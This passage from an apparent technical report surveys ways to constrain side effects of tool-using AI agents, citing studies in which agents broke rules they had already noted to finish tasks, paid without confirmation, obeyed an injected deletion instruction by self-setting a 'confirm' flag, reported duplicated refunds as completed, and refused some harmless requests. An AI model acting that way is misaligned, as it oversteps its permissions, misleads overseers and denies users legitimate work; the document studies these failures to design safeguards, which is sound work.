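Doshi and colleagues write specifications for one agent at a time. Kovalenko and Redchych derive rules from the type of effect a tool has, so the same rules cover every tool of that type. Their simulated world, EffectWorld, includes the office tools from which the inventory borrowed its footprints. Each tool declares its footprint, whether it is idempotent, and one of four effect types:

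| Type | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Work out the date of next Friday | Don't call it if the value is already known |
| Read | Looks at something without changing it | List events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a meeting | First read what it will change |
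| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Issue a refund | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The first two rules prevent wasted calls, and the other two contribute to what Kovalenko and Redchych call *effect safety*. A record of an agent's calls is effect-safe if every destructive call follows a proposal the user confirmed, the agent never repeats a non-idempotent write, and it reads whatever it is about to change.

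A program can check this by replaying the calls against the declarations. Suppose the office agent reads an order and proposes a refund of €40, and the user agrees. The agent issues the refund, the connection times out, and the agent issues it again. The first refund passes the check, but the second fails because the tool isn't idempotent. No one had to write a check specifically for this task. If the developer later added a tool for sending gift vouchers, its declaration would bring it under the same rules.

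The checks depend on correct declarations. According to the inventory, "read ticket" should be declared as a write. If the developer declares it as a read, as its name suggests, the agent could open every ticket in the queue without breaking a rule. The rule for destructive tools is also crude, since it requires confirmation for every reply to a customer. The effect type alone doesn't justify a limit of €100 or a daily budget of 500 recipients.

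Kovalenko and Redchych also trained small language models on examples of correct behaviour. Qwen3-4B's task success rate rose from 53% to 99% on office tasks like those in the training data, from 52% to 81% on a harder set that included new kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools the model had never used.

The habit of asking first carried over less well to the shop. Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 ordinary office tasks, and training nearly eliminated them. In the shop, the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks. The two main trained versions made 24 and 37, and one trained with extra examples of declining unsuitable tools made 64. When a user wanted to buy something, trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks. In one case, the user complained only about the wording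 of the answer, and the model placed the order twice more.

The models had seen only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, not the declarations, so they probably learnt to ask before using particular tools. Adding the effects to the descriptions and varying the tools' names reduced the unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19, too small a change to be sure of. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better. A program outside the model could apply the same declarations to the shop's tools without any training on shops.

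### Telling the model

The easiest way to apply a constraint is to write it down for the agent, but how well this works depends a good deal on where the developer writes it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 office assignments that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as by paying an invoice that lacked a second signature. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it, and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document that the task pointed to.

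Lee and colleagues then told the models to finish the task, and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early. The figures rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of the 98 cases that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents usually broke the rules to achieve the user's goal.

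These assignments were traps, so the rates are surely higher than in ordinary work. They also varied by model. With the instruction to persist, the rate for document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that compliance with a financial regulation ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Mentioning a penalty could reduce compliance, because models then weighed the fine against the gain.

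Shang and colleagues tested how well an instruction constrains a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, when requests try to provoke a violation. Without the policy, the agent made forbidden calls in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy in its instructions, it still did so in 13–15% and also refused about 9% of harmless requests. A separate model, trained to judge each proposed call, made fewer mistakes, but it still let violations through in about 8% of episodes and blocked 6–7% of harmless ones. Shang and colleagues intend this judge for rules that exist only as text, and note that a company can directly use a complete program for checking a rule if one exists.

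### Checking calls outside the model

A check outside the model works only if the agent can't skip it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes *voluntary* compliance, where the agent itself calls the checking program, from *enforced* compliance, where every call has to pass through it. The office agent's harness is a natural place for the checking program because it already passes the model's calls to the tools.

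Some constraints don't need a gate. The developer can enforce the prohibition on deleting tables by removing that permission from the database account. To enforce a budget, the gate needs a counter. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that how much computing a model's answer takes is known only once the answer is complete, so the agent can exceed a computing limit by one call. The number of recipients, however, is in the call before anything is sent, so the gate can block the 501st.

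Preconditions are more complicated because they depend on earlier calls. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of permitted tools would allow the agent to send any amount to anyone. In the paper's system, a language model instead writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, without seeing any data that an attacker could have planted. The refund policy permits a payment only after the agent has listed the transactions, and only to a sender and for an amount that appear in last week's transactions. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the system as without it. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in one test suite and 62–85% in another with longer tasks, even when the attacker was assumed to control the agent fully.

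The exact wording of a precondition matters. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the rule that approval must come before a destructive call in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A violation is a step at which

destructive ∧ ¬ONCE approval,

where ONCE means that the event has happened at some point in the same case. The program recognises an approval by words such as "approve" or "confirm" in the name of an earlier call. A single approval therefore covers every destructive call that follows. For the office agent, the accountant's approval should name one order and one amount, and it should expire after use, like the permissions in AGENTCAP.

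A further limit, which Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge, is that gates can stop a call but can't make the agent do anything. An agent that opens a ticket and then gives up makes no forbidden call for a gate to stop. To enforce a duty to act, the developer needs another program that performs the action or alerts someone if the agent hasn't acted by a deadline. Such a program can easily return a ticket to the queue, but answering the customer is harder to automate.

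Tiffany and colleagues also leave open which permitted actions need a person's confirmation. That depends on how irreversible the action is and how much risk the user accepts, and their system can't infer either from the user's request.

### Finding out what a tool really does

A gate that checks only the name and arguments of a call can't stop effects hidden in the tool's code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as only writing text to a file, but whose code also sends the length of the text to a metrics service over the network. This may be acceptable for an open-source project but not for a secret one.

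Their prototype analyses the tool's code before anyone uses it and lists every effect the code could have, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. A program on the user's side then compares this list with a policy, which might, for example, allow file changes only in the project's folder and forbid network traffic when the work is sensitive. The analysis can't determine in advance which file the agent will choose, so on its own it would have to reject every write. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path when the call happens. The analysis also verifies that every such operation has a sandbox.

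Adam and colleagues tested this on six recorded sessions from three scenarios, each with one session that the user wanted and one with an unwanted effect. Only the combination of analysis and sandboxes handled all six correctly. The analysis alone blocked one legitimate session. A single fixed sandbox around the whole server blocked the same session and let two unwanted effects through.

Six sessions demonstrate the approach but are too few to measure how well it works, and the prototype supports only tools written in Rust. It can't inspect databases or web services, where most of the office agent's effects occur. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also runs tools with imitation versions of the services they depend on, much like the tests on a copy that help build an inventory, but this misses any branch of the code that no test reaches. Adam and colleagues take the policy as given, so someone still has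 to decide which projects are sensitive.

### Whether anyone asks before a destructive call

To get confirmation, a program must ask a person. In the Model Context Protocol, either the server or the *host* (the application the user works in) could do this. The server can ask through a feature called *elicitation*, but only if the host passes the question on. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied both server and host code in November.

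An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server (margin of error 82–95%), based on a sample of 1,000 servers' code repositories. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, 32 have no approval step by default. A sample of destructive tools was then paired with each of the 25 hosts that are finished applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would go ahead without anyone having to approve it. Adding seven closed-source applications, judged from their documentation, lowered this to 47.5%. These figures describe default settings and count each pair once, however many people use it.

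Some servers require a confirmation that the model can supply itself, for instance by setting an argument called "confirm" to true. Such an argument may slow down a careless model, but it doesn't show that a person approved the action. Yao and colleagues added an instruction to a list that the agent had to read, telling it to delete a second note. Even when the added text didn't mention the argument, models set it themselves in 127 of 169 attempted deletions.

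They also calculated what different defaults would change for the 25 applications:

| Change | Destructive pairs without approval | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | – |
| Every host passes on the server's questions | 56.7% | Slightly more questions |
| Every host asks unless a tool's hints mark it as safe | 5.4% | For tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs with a question rises from 32.5% to 82.6% |
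| Every destructive tool refuses unless its server gets an answer | 0% | 71.0% of the destructive pairs end in a refusal |

Asking by default closes most of the gap, but it brings back the problem of users who approve everything. Yao and colleagues measured whether a person has to decide, but not whether that person reads the question. With an inventory, the developer can require approval for only the few entries that need it, so users are asked less often. A request to approve a refund should show the order, the amount and any earlier refund. The developer should configure approval in the host, then try a refund on a copy of the system to check that the request appears.

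### Ways around a constraint

When a constraint blocks one tool, an agent under pressure to finish a task may reach the same result through another. For each constraint, the developer can find such routes by searching the footprints in the inventory for every other entry that can write to the protected resource.

For example, if the gate enforces the mail budget by counting only calls to "send email", the agent can exceed 500 recipients by commenting on tickets, since each visible comment also sends an email. The developer should count messages where they leave the company's mail account, whichever tool caused them. For refunds, the search turns up the database tool, which might be able to alter the payment record that the precondition relies on.

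The database tool appears in every such search because its footprint is a wildcard. As long as it can write to everything, no constraint on the company's own records is secure. This is a strong reason to choose read-only access and a few fixed operations instead.

No footprint covers what people do at the agent's request, such as a payment the accountant makes. The company can prevent such payments only with a rule for the accountant, such as never paying based only on an email from the agent.

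## Effects that appear only when actions combine

An agent can keep to every limit on its individual calls and still cause harm. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed and neither price exceeds the budget, but the total is €1,600. The agent gives up on the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid €900 for a trip that won't happen.

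Complete and accurate entries for both booking tools wouldn't show the overspending, because neither tool overspends by itself. Overspending here is an *emergent effect*, one that no single interaction has. Some emergent effects require several agents or other people's reactions, but this one requires only one agent making two calls.

Telephone engineers call this problem *feature interaction*. Call waiting signals a second call to a subscriber who is already on the phone. Another feature sends callers to voicemail when the line is busy. Each works well alone, but when a subscriber has both, a second call triggers two incompatible responses.

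### Eight kinds of failure

Trofimov and Novikov sort such failures by their source. Some arise because the agent doesn't know whether a call worked. Others come from the structure of a *workflow*, a series of calls with one purpose, such as booking the trip. The rest arise when a workflow interacts with another workflow or an outsider. The table lists all eight, with examples from office work.

| Source | Failure | Example | What the tools would have to offer |
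|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown outcome | Duplicated effect | A refund times out, the agent repeats it, and both go through | An idempotency key |
| Unknown outcome | Missing effect | A refund times out, and the agent closes the ticket although no money moved | A status check that gives the definite outcome |
| Unknown outcome | Orphaned compensation | A payment times out, and the agent reclaims money that it may never have paid | The same check, or a reversal that works only if the payment did |
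| Workflow | Residue | The agent abandons a trip but can't cancel the flight | A cancellation that works, or a provisional booking |
| Workflow | Premature effect | The agent sends a job offer, and the manager then refuses approval | A quote, a trial run or a hold that expires |
| Workflow | Contaminated effect | The agent sends invitations to a room that it later gives up | A lasting identifier for the reservation, so that a program can see what depends on it |
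| Others | Conflicting effects | Two runs of the agent move one meeting to different times | Which resource each call changes, and whether the order matters |
| Others | Phantom effect | A supplier acts on an order that the agent then withdraws | Control over who sees the order, and when |

The missing effect starts with the same time-out as a duplicated refund:

1. The agent requests a €40 refund, but the request gets lost.
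2. The agent sees a time-out and assumes that the refund went through.
3. It closes the ticket, and the customer never gets the money.

The agent doesn't know whether the refund happened. Databases that work together have a procedure for resolving this kind of uncertainty after a failure, but an outside tool usually doesn't, so the agent remains uncertain until the tool offers an idempotency key or a reliable status check.

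The contaminated invitation arises when an agent pursues two plans at once:

1. For plan A, the agent reserves Room 4.
2. For plan B, it sees the reservation and invites twelve people to Room 4.
3. It chooses plan B, drops plan A and releases the room.

If an agent releases a reserved room after inviting twelve people to it, the release succeeds but the invitations now give the wrong address. To prevent this, the reservation needs an identifier that the invitation can refer to, so that a program can hold the invitation until the reservation is final.

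The conflict over the meeting involves two runs of the office agent:

1. Both runs read that the meeting is at ten.
2. One run moves it to two o'clock to suit a customer.
3. The other run moves it to four to suit a colleague.

The final time depends on which run wrote last. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, is based on the observation that a value the agent has read stays in its context as a fixed premise. The second run therefore continues to treat ten as the meeting time. The calendar could prevent the conflict by letting an update include the version of the event it is based on, and rejecting the update if the event has changed since.

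Trofimov and Novikov explain why there are eight. After an unclear outcome, an agent can repeat the call, assume it worked or try to undo it, and each choice can go wrong in one way. They don't claim to have proved that the list is complete, and it leaves out planning mistakes, security breaches and tools with incorrect descriptions. The Model Context Protocol's hints don't fully cover any of the remedies in the last column, so a developer has to check each tool for them.

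### How often agents repeat an action

Duplicated effects are the easiest of the eight to measure. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested nine models in six simulated services, such as billing and email, and injected network faults. A hidden ledger recorded every effect. The 56–74% range that Kovalenko and Redchych cite comes from this experiment and combines results for two faults.

When a write succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way and arrived 90 seconds later, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. The duplication rate in this case ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent sees an ordinary success message and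 has no reason to check.

These rates apply to runs with a deliberate fault, not to everyday calls. Runs without a fault had no duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a manager who read only the agent's reports would seldom learn about the duplicate.

No amount of checking solves the problem of the late request, because until a delayed request arrives, every check gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. An agent that eventually finishes the task when a request is lost must resend it after some wait. If a delayed request takes longer than that to arrive, the agent resends it too, and the action happens twice.

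Waiting helps if someone knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting a full hour produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs, and each run took 50 minutes on average. With idempotency keys on every write, the rate was 92% and runs took about a minute. Most of the remaining failures with keys came from agents that sent the first request without one.

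This exposes a gap in the office agent's refund constraint, which allows a refund only if the payment record shows no earlier one for that order. If an earlier refund is still in progress, the record doesn't show it yet, so the second refund passes. The gate should therefore attach a key made from the order number to every refund request, if the payment system accepts keys. If it doesn't, a refund request that times out should go to the accountant.

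### Too many combinations to list

A developer might extend the inventory by adding an entry for each combination of calls. With *n* tools, there are *n*^*k* possible sequences of *k* calls. The office agent's seven tools make 49 ordered pairs and 343 ordered triples, which someone could review in a week or two. Fifty tools make 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples.

An agent could realistically have fifty tools. The median server in Trofimov and Novikov's census offers 11, so an agent connected to five such servers has about 55. *MCP-Bench* (2025), a test of how well agents use tools, attaches more than 100 extra tools to every task.

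These counts also include only one kind of use for each tool. If each of the office agent's tools had ten meaningfully different uses, there would be 4,900 pairs and 343,000 triples. The effect of each combination can depend on the state of the tickets, the calendar and the budget. Most combinations are surely harmless, but the developer has to find the harmful ones.

Sampling combinations of actions is more practical than listing them all. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose realistic series of tool calls, along with situations in which each series could go wrong. It also condenses existing safety tests into short rules and adds them to the agent's instructions. The rules prevented every unsafe case in those tests, but in newly generated cases across five simulated settings, GPT-5 still acted unsafely 7–13% of the time and Qwen3-32B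 28–46%.

In one of these cases, a user asked an agent to reply to an invoice using the payment link from the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from another, possibly fraudulent one. The agent was allowed to read emails and reply to them, and the harm came from how it combined the two actions.

The judge in these tests was another language model that was 91.5% accurate, so some of GPT-5's apparent failures may be the judge's mistakes. Generating more cases kept revealing new failures, but with diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues don't claim the method could find them all.

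### The frame and ramification problems

Early AI researchers met the theoretical form of this difficulty, the *frame problem*, when they tried to describe actions in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the problem in 1969: how to represent what an action doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a program given only two facts, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and moves it to the garden, the program can't conclude that the object is still blue, because neither fact rules out a colour change during the move. With *M* actions and *N* properties, a programmer would have to add almost *M* × *N* statements about what doesn't change.

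Logicians found workable solutions to the frame problem based on a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. An inventory relies on the same default. The entry for moving a meeting doesn't mention refunds, so readers rightly assume refunds stay as they are. But the default is safe only if the entry lists every change, including indirect ones.

Handling those indirect effects is called the *ramification problem*. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) illustrates this with a circuit in which a bulb is on exactly when two switches are both closed. Closing the first switch lights the bulb only if the second is already closed. An inventory entry for "close the first switch" therefore can't give the effect on the bulb without describing the rest of the circuit.

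Listing every case soon becomes impractical. If one switch belongs to *n* such circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb, a complete list of its effects needs 2^(*n*+1) rules, one for each combination of switch positions. For ten circuits, that is 2,048 rules. In the worst case, adding one dependency means rewriting the whole list.

An indirect effect can also require two actions. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) discusses a suitcase that springs open once both its latches are up. If both latches start down, lifting only one leaves the suitcase shut, so testing each action separately from that starting point would never show it opening.

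Thielscher's solution is to keep only the direct effects in an action's entry and to write the dependencies separately, as causal rules. One rule is that closing the first switch causes the light to come on if the second is closed. A program applies the direct effect, then the rules one at a time, until it reaches a possible state of the circuit. The rules need a direction because, given only that the light is on exactly when both switches are closed, a program could equally well infer that closing the first switch opens the second.

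The office agent's developer can copy this by keeping two lists, one of the tools' direct effects and one of the systems' automatic reactions. A single rule, such as "A comment visible to the customer pauses the deadline if the ticket is open", would then cover every tool that can add a comment, including tools the company connects later.

The developer still has to know the reactions. According to the encyclopedia, the technical frame problem is more or less solved, but the broader question of how anyone could establish that they have considered every relevant consequence is still open. Its example is a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard and also moves a spoon that was in the cup. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. A developer listing reactions has the same problem, and in practice stops when they run out of time.

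### Checking pairs that share a footprint

One way to reduce the number of combinations is to examine only calls that touch the same thing. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, borrow the rule from databases. Let *R* be the set of items that a task reads and *W* the set that it writes. Tasks 1 and 2 conflict if

*W*₁ ∩ (*R*₂ ∪ *W*₂) ≠ ∅ or *W*₂ ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ *W*₁) ≠ ∅.

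Two actions may interact if one writes something that the other reads or writes. The office agent's developer can test pairs of inventory entries this way, treating budgets and quotas as things that a call writes. Sending emails and posting visible comments both use the mail quota, so that pair needs attention. Listing events and issuing a refund share nothing, so the developer can skip that pair. The rule would also have flagged the flight and hotel bookings, but only if someone had recorded that both use up the travel budget, which neither tool takes as an argument.

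Mraz and colleagues tried the idea on a programming task split among several agents. Running the parts in parallel took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but the result was faulty because some parts depended on others in ways the plan had missed. Once the plan included those dependencies, the task succeeded and still ran 1.23 times as fast as the one-by-one version.

The main limit is that nobody knows a footprint in full until the agent has finished, because agents decide what to read as they work. Comparing only what the agents write can miss conflicts. In one of the paper's examples, an agent finds no references to a piece of code and deletes it, while another sees the code and adds a reference to it. They edit different files, so their changes merge without warning, but the program no longer works.

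The rule also works poorly for information that passes through the agent itself. For example, reading a ticket and emailing a supplier share no file, quota or record, but the agent can carry information from one to the other. Mraz and colleagues count the agent's context as part of a footprint, but every call adds something to the context, so every pair of calls would conflict.

### Tracking information across calls

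Suppose a customer reports a leaking valve, and her ticket contains her name, her address and the week when she will be away from home. The agent reads the ticket, then emails the valve's manufacturer to order a spare part and pastes in the ticket's text. The agent is allowed to read tickets and email suppliers, and the email is well within its daily limit. But by combining the two actions, the agent discloses to another company when her home will be empty.

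This requires a limit on information flow that covers both calls. *AGATE* (2026) uses this approach against attacks that split a harmful act across several legitimate operations, and it carries information about sources from one operation to the next. For the office agent, the gate could label everything in a ticket as belonging to that customer. The constraint would then allow labelled information to go only to the customer or to staff.

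It is hard to decide what should keep the label after the model has rewritten it. A gate that checks only for copied text will miss a paraphrase such as "she's away next week". But if the gate labels everything the agent writes after reading the ticket, the agent can't tell the manufacturer which valve is leaking. The calendar agent that couldn't tell Bob the new time of his meeting had a similar problem.

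A narrower channel avoids most of this. The developer can replace free-form emails to suppliers with a form that has fields for the machine's model, the part number and the quantity, each with a fixed list of permitted values. The agent can then read the whole ticket, but the form gives it no field for an address. However, a person must write to the supplier about any fault that doesn't fit the form.

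### Checking a model of the agent

A developer can also describe the tools in a formal model and have software search it for harmful combinations. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, does this with rules of the form "whoever has all of these also gets that". Take *u*₁ as access to customers' data, *u*₂ as the ability to write to outsiders and *f* as a disclosure. The only rule is

{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*.

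An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ never reaches *f*, but an agent with both does. Spera concludes that checking each part separately can't guarantee that the whole is safe. Spera acknowledges that the proof is no longer than this example. Security engineers have long known about the phenomenon.

The method is more useful than the theorem. A program starts with what the agent has and applies the rules until nothing new follows. If anything forbidden appears, the combination is unsafe. The program doesn't need to go through every sequence, and it takes time roughly proportional to the size of the model. Spera states that it is computationally hard to decide whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one member makes it safe. That looks like a mistake, because the program can test the set again with each member removed in turn. Finding all the minimal sets is the slow part,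 since there can be exponentially many.

Spera found that 42.6% of the recorded runs of multi-tool agents contained a step that required a combination of earlier steps. These were ordinary dependencies rather than harms, but they show that such joint conditions are common.

Spera's model can't represent a mail quota because nothing in it gets used up. Doshi and colleagues checked their calendar agent with a method that can represent one, *bounded model checking*, which searches sequences of calls up to a chosen length. Even seven tools allow about 282 million sequences of ten calls, but model-checking software can rule out many at once without trying each one.

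The bound on search depth can hide harms that build up slowly. An agent that sends emails one at a time exceeds its limit of 500 recipients only at the 501st, so a ten-step search finds no violation. The developer can get around this by setting the limit to three in the model, provided that the real system behaves the same way at 500 as the model does at three. Neither method can find a reaction that nobody put into the model.

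### Constraints on totals and end states

The developer can instead constrain the result, whichever calls produce it. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011) points out that constraints on states don't depend on any particular action and so apply to all of them. One such constraint is that the total refunded for an order never exceeds its price. If the company later allowed several partial refunds per order, three refunds of €90 on a €200 order would each be below the €100 threshold for the accountant's approval, but the constraint would block the third because it would bring the total to €270.

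To enforce such a constraint, a program needs a running record. *LedgerAgent* (2026) builds this record from the tools' replies and checks it before any tool call that would change something, without querying the model again. This works when only the agent changes the data. The web shop also uses the mail quota, so a record of the agent's own emails would show more quota left than there is.

Parallel calls can exceed a budget even when the record is accurate. If the gate compares the flight and the hotel with the €1,500 budget before either booking appears in the record, both pass. The gate has to set aside €900 as soon as it approves the flight. That leaves €600, which is too little for the hotel, so the gate blocks it. The total stays within budget, but the user has a flight and nowhere to stay. To avoid this, the agent needs prices or temporary holds from both companies before it commits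 to either. If a tool offers only immediate, final purchases, no program on the agent's side can guarantee that both bookings happen or neither does.

A constraint on states also doesn't specify what to do when an action would violate it. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) notes that refusing the action and repairing the result can both satisfy the same constraint, so someone has to choose between them. For the third refund, the company might prefer to pay the remaining €20 rather than refuse the refund entirely.

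Finally, a harmful series of steps can lead to an acceptable end state. If the agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the accounts balance, but the customer may have been overdrawn in between. The disclosure to the valve manufacturer leaves every record in the company's database correct, so only a constraint on the email itself could have prevented it.

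## Effects that build up across agents or through people's reactions

The support desk's agent searches colleagues' calendars up to 20 times a minute. An outside provider hosts calendars for many companies on servers that can answer 60,000 requests a minute. The agent uses at most about 0.03% of that capacity, so the raters gave this effect the lowest rating on every scale. But 5,000 companies have connected an agent like this one. Together the agents send up to 100,000 requests a minute, and at that peak 40,000 of them fail.

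All 5,000 inventories can be accurate even if none contains an entry that anyone would rate significant. Examining one agent more closely doesn't show whether the service is half empty or overloaded, because the agent's calls look the same in both cases. It also doesn't reveal harm that occurs only when two agents act at once, or when customers, markets or institutions adjust to what agents do.

### Small contributions to a shared limit

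ISO counts impacts that a firm only contributes to, so a careful developer would at least list the overload. The raters then drop it because they judge how much this agent contributes, and taking the agent offline would only lower the load from 100,000 requests to 99,980.

The harm also starts suddenly. With 3,000 agents, the service is at capacity and every request succeeds. With 2,000 more agents behaving the same way, two requests in five fail. If every harness repeats its failed calls a minute later, the service receives 140,000 requests in that minute and 80,000 of them fail. A calendar search is listed in the office agent's inventory as "safe to repeat", but this is true only while few other agents are repeating theirs.

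*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) takes the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" from the economist Alfred Kahn and applies it to damage of this kind. Its examples include acid rain, the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades and the loss of prime farmland. A county can lose its farmland as one farmer after another sells a field to a builder, without anyone deciding that the county should lose it. Odum recommends looking at the whole system instead of its parts.

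Environmental assessors try to do this in *cumulative effects assessment*. They start with the thing at risk, such as a river, and add up what all past, present and planned projects take from it or put into it. A register of aspects starts with one firm's activities, so two firms on the same river may never learn their combined discharge. An assessor of the calendar service would start with its 60,000 requests a minute. Only the provider has that total, since each company sees only its own agent's calls.

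### Agents that are harmless alone

In 2020, Saisubramanian and colleagues listed side effects among several agents, and how to identify which agent caused them, as open questions. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) addresses both. In one of its examples, robots carry shelves in a warehouse. A single robot with a large shelf can use a narrow corridor without trouble, but several at once block it for the people who work there. Each robot has all the information it needs for its own task but none about the blocked corridor.

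Their method has four steps:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task.
2. A central monitor works out a joint penalty for the side effects of all the plans together.
3. The monitor divides this penalty among the robots, according to how much each could have reduced it.
4. The robots plan again. Each still puts its task first, but avoids its share of the penalty where the task allows.

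For the third step, the monitor compares the current state *s* with states that differ only in something that robot *i* controls and that matters to the side effect, such as the size of its shelf. Let *R*(*s*) be the joint penalty, *m*ᵢ the lowest penalty that robot *i* could have achieved by itself, and *R*\* the highest penalty possible. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the robot's raw score is

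*b*ᵢ = ½ (*R*\* + *R*(*s*) − *m*ᵢ),

and its share of the penalty is *R*(*s*) × *b*ᵢ / Σ*b*, where Σ*b* is the sum of all the raw scores.

Suppose the penalty is 10 whenever two or more robots in the corridor carry large shelves. Robots A and B carry large shelves and C carries a small one. Either A or B could have reduced the penalty to 0 by carrying a smaller shelf, so each has a raw score of 10. C couldn't have reduced the penalty, and its raw score is 5. The penalty is split 4, 4 and 2, so C is penalized for a problem it didn't contribute to. That looks like a flaw in the formula, although Rustagi and Saisubramanian promise only that robots already doing their best receive smaller penalties than the others.

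They simulated the warehouse, a kitchen, and underwater robots that damage coral when several of them carry chemical samples past it. The method lowered the penalty more than the alternatives, even though only half of the robots replanned. They also tested it on two real robots, on a course where some side effects were unavoidable. The robots ran into side effects 40.33% of the time with their original plans and 10.33% with the new ones. A rival method, in which each robot weighs its own reward against the effect on others, raised the figure to 46.83%. With only two robots, the joint penalty was small, so each robot did less to avoid side effects.

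A company could use a similar arrangement for its own agents. Suppose the coffee machine company adds a second agent to manage its stock. Either agent can run a long database query without shoppers noticing, but two such queries at once slow the website. A monitor on the database can detect both and delay one.

However, somebody must first specify slow pages as a harm. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the monitor has a model of the side effects, from its designers or from human feedback. The monitor must also be able to change the agents' plans, and nobody has that authority over the agents of 5,000 companies.

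### When people and markets adjust

Suppose the office agent pays refunds below €100 within a minute. When customers hear about it, some claim for small faults they would once have ignored, and a few invent faults. The agent handles each claim as before, and its inventory entry for refunds is still correct, but the company now pays out more.

Researchers who study biofuels met a much larger effect of this kind. To compare ethanol made from corn with gasoline, they had counted the emissions from growing the corn, refining it and burning the fuel, then subtracted the carbon that the corn took from the air as it grew. Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, added what happens when farmers elsewhere replace the corn that people and animals no longer get. Their figures are in grams of greenhouse gas per megajoule of fuel,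 with each gas converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that has the same warming effect:

| Stage | Gasoline | Corn ethanol by itself | Corn ethanol with land-use change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the raw material | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Refining | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Burning | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| Carbon taken up by the corn | 0 | −62 | −62 |
| Clearing land elsewhere | not counted | not counted | 104 |
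| Total (rounded) | 92 | 74 | 177 |
| Compared with gasoline | – | 20% lower | 93% higher |

The 104 grams come from a chain of reactions in a model of world agriculture:

1. The United States makes 56 billion more litres of ethanol a year, which takes the corn from 12.8 million hectares.
2. Prices rise by 40% for corn, 20% for soybeans and 17% for wheat, and American exports of all three fall.
3. Farmers around the world respond by bringing 10.8 million hectares of new land under cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil.
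4. Each hectare releases 351 tonnes of greenhouse gas on average, or about 3.8 billion tonnes altogether.
5. Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, this comes to 104 grams per megajoule.

By this estimate, ethanol would need 167 years to make up for the cleared land. An analyst could find the suppliers missing from Lenzen's truncated inventories by tracing the supply chain further back, but could not find this forest that way, because the ethanol plant neither owns the land in Brazil nor buys anything from it.

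A rule on the plant's own conduct would not prevent the clearing either. Searchinger and colleagues point out that if a government banned biofuels grown on former forest, biofuel plants would buy corn from existing fields, and food growers would clear the forest instead. A refund limit could fail in the same way. If the company stopped the agent from refunding more than €100 per order, customers who had learnt to expect quick refunds might split their purchases into smaller orders.

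### Attributional and consequential inventories

An *attributional* inventory adds up the effects that belong to a product or activity as things stand. The 74 grams for ethanol are an attributional figure. A *consequential* inventory estimates how the world would change because of a decision:

effect of the decision = total effects if someone takes it − total effects if nobody does.

According to *The changing nature of life cycle assessment*, consequential analysis emerged in the wider debate alongside the idea of indirect land-use change. An analyst using this approach needs an economic model of how people respond as well as the inventory total.

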